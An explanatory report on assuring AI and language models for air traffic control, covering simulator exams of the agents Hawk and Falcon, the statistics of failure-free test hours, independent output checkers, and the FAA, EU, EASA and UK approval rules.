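Service providers generally want controllers to stay in charge for now, but they have different plans for the future. NATS is testing a system called Aimee at Heathrow that monitors aircraft through cameras, processes transcribed radio calls and alerts controllers to potential conflicts. Scientific American reports that controllers in a digital tower would no longer have to scan continuously in every direction, and that Aimee might someday make decisions itself. Andy Taylor of NATS, a former controller, says that Aimee can learn to detect the same things a controller looks for, such as whether an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway. NATS owns the company that equipped Aimee, so it has a commercial interest in the system. The Bowden experiment suggests that controllers who stop scanning may miss whatever Aimee fails to flag.

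The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Netherlands and its neighbours, instead wants software to take full control of simple, routine flights and leave the complex ones entirely to controllers (de Rooij, 2025, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*). De Rooij argues that gradually automating more of the work on every flight leads to boredom, loss of skill and poor awareness of the traffic. Dividing up the flights makes it clear who is responsible for each one and keeps controllers practising on the difficult ones. The drawback is that nobody approves each instruction to the routine flights, so the software has to be good enough to work without that check.

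De Rooij tested the idea in simulators with professional controllers from Maastricht. In the first experiment, the controllers chose which flights to give the software and mostly ignored its suggestions about which to hand over. Most of them also rejected giving it a whole area of airspace. They preferred to divide flights by how much each one interacted with others. Controllers preferred the same division in a later, more realistic experiment, where it was also slightly more efficient. The experiments also showed that the software needed to be able to give the same instructions as the controllers and follow the same agreements with neighbouring sectors, to reduce conflicts between its flights and theirs.

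The American controllers' union has objected to being left out of the design of SMART. Its objection does not establish how much authority the union would accept for software that instructs aircraft. But involving controllers early can help, as it did in the Maastricht experiments, where controllers identified a poor way of dividing the work while it was still a simulation.

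## Testing and approving a system for operational use

Before a provider lets software control aircraft, it needs enough evidence to convince itself and its regulator that the software is safe, because it cannot wait for accidents to find out. This includes evidence about the supervising controller, since safety depends partly on which errors the controller catches.

### The order of the work

The details of testing and approval vary between countries, but the steps generally follow the same order. For example, an air traffic service provider might want a readback checker that uses a language model to warn en-route controllers when a pilot reads back the wrong level.

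1. Define the task and its conditions. The provider might limit the checker to calls in English in one high-altitude sector. It should also state what the checker is not for, such as judging whether the clearance was a good one.
2. Identify the hazards. The checker could miss an error, distract the controller with a false alarm, or stop working without anyone noticing. Controllers might also listen less carefully once they have it.
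3. Set a tolerable rate for each failure. A missed error is less serious if the controller usually catches it anyway, so this rate depends on how much controllers come to rely on the checker.
4. Test in simulation, with poor radio reception, unfamiliar accents and emergencies as well as routine calls.
5. Run the checker alongside controllers without authority. It processes live calls, but only engineers see its alerts.
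6. Apply for approval. The regulator examines the evidence and approves the checker for the stated conditions, asks for more evidence or refuses.
7. Monitor it in use. Accuracy could fall if, for example, a new airline starts flying through the sector.
8. Reassess it after each change, whether to the model, its instructions or the airspace.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) recommends that authorities ask about most of these points before they discuss detailed routes to approval. It suggests asking, for example, whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. EASA adds that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, which fits the results of the experiments in which controllers used faulty aids.

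Step 5, often called shadow running, works better for a readback checker than for software that issues instructions. In shadow mode, the checker receives the same calls as it would in real use. Software that issues instructions can be tested this way only until the controller first disagrees with it. If the software would have turned Skyline 214 left but the controller descends it instead, nobody sees what would have happened after the left turn. Engineers can simulate that, but they are then relying on simulation again.

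### An exam for machines

Simulation tests need a standard for acceptable performance, and researchers usually invent their own. In a January 2026 study from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Carvell and colleagues instead adapted an exam that already existed for people.

NATS teaches its trainees a five-month Basic course, which includes about 30 simulator exercises set in an invented sector called Medway. The course must meet British legal requirements for controller training. Over a year of workshops, controllers and instructors helped researchers turn it into Machine Basic Training, a version for AI agents that runs in a detailed computer model of British air traffic. Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as their developers like, but the exam exercises stay hidden until the test, as they do for students.

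The exam consists of three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches each one, grades several competencies on a four-level scale and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then considers the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. A candidate needs a satisfactory result in every competency to pass, and there is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated mistake is unlikely to fail a candidate, but repeated mistakes may.

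Machine Basic Training covers four of the course's six competencies: safety, controlling (such as giving accurate headings and timely climbs), planning, and coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed). It leaves out communication and human factors.

The researchers tested two prototype agents. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules, which its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training materials. Falcon plans a series of points and levels for each aircraft, then repeatedly varies these plans to search for an efficient set that is safe and meets the exit requirements.

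The table gives the assessor's verdicts, with "pass" for a satisfactory result and "fail" for an unsatisfactory one.

| Agent and exam date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint. Its solutions looked less like the techniques instructors teach, since it tends to produce highly optimised paths rather than orderly, repeatable ones.

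The written reports helped Hawk's developers more than a score alone would have. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft missed their exit levels, one by enough to involve two sectors above. The assessor also found Hawk's plans too short-term. The developers changed Hawk to give more priority to exit levels, detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed level.

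The paper describes only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably took the same ones both times, and its developers had read the first reports before the second attempt. Its August grades may therefore overstate how well it would do on new exercises.

### Why both agents failed on safety

Neither agent lost separation in its exam, but both failed on safety because the course requires controllers to ensure separation as well as maintain it. The assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety, and noted that Hawk had failed to ensure separation six times and had issued one unsafe clearance "with retrospective headings applied".

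Hawk apparently gave the clearance first and the headings that made it safe afterwards, like the controller in the earlier example who clears Skyline 214 straight to flight level 340 and plans to turn it later. In a simulator, the second command always arrives, so the two aircraft never come close.

This standard should apply to software as well as to people, even though a computer is less likely to get distracted and forget the second instruction. Pilots may still be slow to respond and winds may differ from the forecast, and Carvell and colleagues include both among the uncertainties that a safe plan must allow for. The software can also fail, and a controller who has to take over suddenly is much better off if the aircraft will stay apart for a few minutes without further instructions.

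Both agents would have had perfect safety scores if the researchers had counted only losses of separation. Several simulator studies of LLMs resolving conflicts relied on such counts, so an instructor would probably grade the same runs lower than the success rates suggest.

### How much the grades show

Grades from human judges are useful only if the judges broadly agree. To check this, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded exercises, some performed by human trainees and some by AI agents. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.64. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, but this is not separate evidence of agreement because the two measures are closely related mathematically.

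The instructors agreed with each other much more than they would have by chance, and they graded machines about as consistently as people. But their agreement was far from perfect, and two instructors could easily disagree about a borderline candidate. Having an assessor review all the reports should help.

The simulator also has to be accurate, since an aircraft that climbs too quickly might avoid a conflict that the exercise was meant to contain. The researchers replayed trainees' instructions from 46 runs of the exam exercises and compared the flight paths with those in the college's simulator. The average errors were at most 0.26 NM horizontally and 37 feet vertically. In the worst exercise, about 8% of aircraft exceeded the error limits of 2.5 NM or 500 feet. The researchers checked these cases by hand to make sure the errors had not created or removed a conflict.

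No language model has taken the exam in the rounds that Carvell and colleagues report, but one could, since any agent that can send commands to the simulator can take it. The exam would not test the model's radio calls, however, and the examiners can switch off the wind if an agent cannot handle it. The Basic course is also only the first stage of training, and a person who passes it still needs much more training before controlling real traffic alone.

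Passing the exercises would also be weaker evidence of competence for an LLM than for a trainee controller. An LLM that handles three difficult exercises well could still treat 500 feet as more than 2,000, an error that examiners can assume a trainee with the same results would not make.

### Counting failure-free hours

Developers might hope to settle the matter with much longer tests. If software fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

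e^(−λT)

To support a claim that the true rate is below λ with 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that software failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of getting through it. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

T = 3.0 ÷ λ

If a regulator tolerated one dangerous failure in 10 million hours (an illustrative figure), the software would have to run for about 30 million hours without one to show that it met this limit. That would take about 3,400 years in a single sector.

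| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time in one sector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 12 days |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |

One failure during the test would raise the requirement in the last row to about 47 million hours. By the same formula, 90 minutes of exam without a loss of separation rule out only a rate above two an hour. This slightly understates the evidence for Hawk and Falcon, because the exercises contain more conflicts than an ordinary hour of traffic, but three exercises can still reveal little about rare failures.

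Running the 30-million-hour test in 100 sectors at once would cut the time to 34 years. In simulation, 10,000 copies running in real time could finish in about four months, but at 200 instructions an hour, an LLM would have to generate six billion instructions. Simulated hours also provide evidence only about failures that the simulation can produce, so a simulation without garbled radio calls would provide no evidence about how the software handles them.

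The count must also restart when the model changes, unless the developer can show that the change does not matter. If 100 sectors used one version continuously for a year, they would accumulate 876,000 hours, about 3% of the total. By then, the supplier would probably have released a newer version.

### Evidence besides test hours

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software, so engineers support the claim that it is safe partly with evidence about how they designed it. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains this approach and why AI disrupts it. Conventional methods depend on the designer being able to explain every aspect of the design. In a sequencing program, for example, an engineer can trace the rule that a medium aircraft must land 150 seconds behind a heavy one to the lines of code that enforce it.

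The FAA notes that these links break with a learned model. Nobody can identify which numerical values in an LLM enforce the 150 seconds. Engineers also normally list how each part can fail and what would follow, but they may be unable to identify a learned model's failures in advance.

Developers can get around part of this problem by having an independent checker screen the LLM's output and testing each separately. Suppose the LLM makes a dangerous error no more than once in 1,000 hours, and the checker misses no more than one in 10,000 of those errors. Together they let through at most one error in 10 million hours. Showing the first figure with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours without a dangerous error, or four months of continuous operation in one sector. Showing the second with the same confidence takes about 30,000 test errors, which a computer can generate quickly, and the checker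 has to catch them all. There is then at least 90% confidence that both figures hold.

This calculation works only if the checker catches the LLM's real errors as reliably as it catches the test errors. In the Amsterdam example, a checker using the same minute-old position for Harbour 31 would have passed the bad clearance every time. The calculation also requires a very good LLM. At 200 instructions an hour, if one in 1,000 were dangerously wrong, the checker could miss only one error in two million. Nearly all the evidence of safety would then have to come from the checker, which is feasible if the checker is a short program that engineers can analyse line by line.

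In its roadmap, the FAA reasonably asks why, in such arrangements, a secondary system that can guarantee safe performance isn't used as the main one. In air traffic control, a checker can reject a bad clearance but usually cannot work out a better one. A simple backup might also be safe but wasteful if, for instance, it left the largest wake gap between every pair of arrivals.

EASA also wants evidence about a model's training and test data, including how developers selected and labelled it and whether it represents the conditions of use. For example, a speech recogniser trained only on clear recordings might do badly on a noisy frequency even if its test score was high. Other evidence can come from deliberate attempts to make the system fail, tests of how it responds to small changes in input, and trials with controllers.

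Much of the evidence needed for approval is hard to get for a general-purpose chatbot. The supplier usually keeps the training data and the model's weights private. It sells the chatbot for almost any purpose, so it has no reason to prove that the chatbot works for air traffic control. It may also change the model without notice. A regulator may need test evidence and audit access that the air traffic provider does not have. With an open model, the air traffic provider can at least keep one version and examine it, although it may still know little about the training data.

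According to the FAA's roadmap, AI cannot be accountable, so the designer must take responsibility for the system unless the law assigns it to someone else. A company that builds an air traffic system around an LLM could accept that responsibility, but the supplier of a public chatbot has not agreed to do so.

EASA suggests that some tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if people or other software fully and independently verify their output. An LLM that drafts training exercises might be exempt if a program checks the conflicts and an instructor reviews each exercise. A tool that summarises a day's radio calls would not be exempt if verifying the summary required listening to every call and nobody did so.

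### American rules

The FAA both regulates aviation and runs most American air traffic control, so it needs rules for its own software as well as for other organisations' products. The roadmap deals mainly with AI in aircraft. It is a plan, not a regulation, and it explicitly excludes using AI to make airspace more efficient.

The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed while in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Each new version of a learned system needs its own safety assurance. An LLM whose internal values stay the same between updates would count as learned AI, even though its answers depend on the conversation so far. The FAA gave learning AI a lower priority, expected it to remain a research topic for more than three years, and thought it might need new regulations.

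LLMs appear in the roadmap mostly as possible tools for writing and testing software or reviewing safety documents, with a warning that they can produce false material. In 2024, the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. It planned position papers on particular uses for early 2026 but set no date for its more general advisory circulars. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) evaluates current methods for verifying safety-critical learned systems, again focusing on aircraft.

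An earlier notice for the FAA's own staff, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024), required people to review all generative AI output for accuracy and completeness. It also barred staff from entering non-public information into tools outside secure government systems. The notice was an interim policy and expired on 3 October 2025.

The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is mandatory across the department, including the FAA, although parts of the department can request waivers. Staff may use only authorised AI, so an FAA controller who used an unauthorised chatbot on a work system would break the policy. The policy does not cover products used by airlines or other regulated companies. The published copy is dated 26 August but gives its effective date as "July XX", so it is unclear exactly when it took effect.

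The policy defines high-impact AI partly by whether its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect safety or critical infrastructure. The department's data and AI chief normally approves such uses, but delegates that authority for FAA systems in line with the FAA's independent legal powers, so the FAA can end up approving its own AI.

In the October letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), members of Congress asked whether, before SMART's launch, the FAA had a signed safety risk document and had formally decided to put the system into service. They also cited a White House budget office memorandum that treats AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. That status requires testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and sufficient training for operators. The lawmakers asked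 whether the department had classified SMART as high-impact and requested written reasons if it had not.

In *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, Ryan (2026) reports that 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they still had no substantive information proving the FAA had properly validated SMART before extending it nationwide. They asked what data the FAA had used for validation and what would happen to air traffic control if the software failed, and requested an answer by 30 November. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout.

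The FAA says that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, and it has ruled out the software as a contributor to the ground stop of 13 November. That separation is a safeguard and reduces what the FAA has to prove, but it does not show that SMART's recommendations are good.

### European rules

Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, an air traffic provider in the EU that wants to change its equipment, procedures or staffing arrangements must notify its authority and support the change with a safety assessment. If the authority decides to review the change, the provider must wait for approval. The regulation is not specific to AI, so the same rules would apply to introducing a language model in a control room. Two regulations from 2023 add requirements for ground equipment and for the organisations that design or produce it. EASA plans to amend all three regulations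 as part of its work on AI.

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets binding general rules for AI according to risk. Its requirements for high-risk systems apply to air traffic control indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that legislators must take those requirements into account when they write aviation rules. A provider therefore has to follow the resulting aviation rules instead of a separate approval process under the Act. The Act also imposes duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, but meeting them does not make a chatbot suitable for controlling aircraft.

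EASA published its first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its detailed specifications for trustworthy AI are still only proposed, and EASA intends them to work later in aviation domains beyond those that Article 108 names. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA's summary of its work in September 2026 does not mention the second proposal.

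The summary lists new draft guidance, published on 3 June 2026. EASA sorts AI into levels by how it shares work with people. CHATATC and a readback checker would probably be at level 1, which covers assistance. Software that transmitted clearances while a controller watched would be at level 2, where AI acts automatically under human oversight. The unsupervised chatbot in the Amsterdam example would be at level 3, which covers advanced automation with little or no human intervention. Guidance from March 2024 covered levels 1 and 2.

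EASA listed LLMs among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at its AI conference in September, which suggests that it has not yet settled its approach to them. The summary includes the question of how providers will detect a decline in performance after deployment, but it has no separate rules for models that keep learning.

### The British regulator

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates NATS. Britain kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373 after leaving the EU, so British providers are also legally required to justify changes to their systems, whatever technology they use.

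Machine Basic Training takes its objectives from the British legal rules for training people, which the CAA enforces, but it is not a legal test for software. An agent that passed would not receive a licence, and NATS could not put it into service based on that result alone. Carvell and colleagues plan to discuss more formal methods of assurance with the regulator.

### The joint industry standard

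Regulators often accept an industry standard as one way to meet their requirements. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one for machine learning in aviation. SAE calls the standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that August. The committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

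The standard covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning. It is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it. The FAA's roadmap describes the committee's work as a standard for learned AI, so the standard is not meant for models that change while in service. EUROCAE listed separate work on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027. Developers use reinforcement learning to train many current LLMs, so the gap could matter even for a model that does not change after training.

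| Document | Binding? | Does it cover LLMs? | Does it cover models that keep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | No | Mostly as tools for software and safety documents | Leaves them to further research |
| DOT AI policy | Yes, for the department's own use | Yes, as generative AI | Has no separate rules for them |
| EU Regulation 2017/373 | Yes | Yes, as a change to a provider's systems | Yes, on the same basis |
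| EU AI Act | Yes, but indirectly for air traffic control | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| EASA's AI proposals | No | Still under discussion | EASA's September summary has no separate rules |
| UK rules on system changes | Yes | Yes, as a change to a provider's systems | Yes, on the same basis |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Only if a regulator or contract requires it | As machine learning in general | No |

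None of these documents bans language models from air traffic control, but no regulator appears to have published an accepted method for showing that one is safe enough to instruct aircraft. A provider would have to agree with its authority, case by case, on what evidence is needed. The FAA already works this way with companies that want to put AI in aircraft. It writes criteria for each project and encourages the companies to begin with functions whose failure would have only minor effects.
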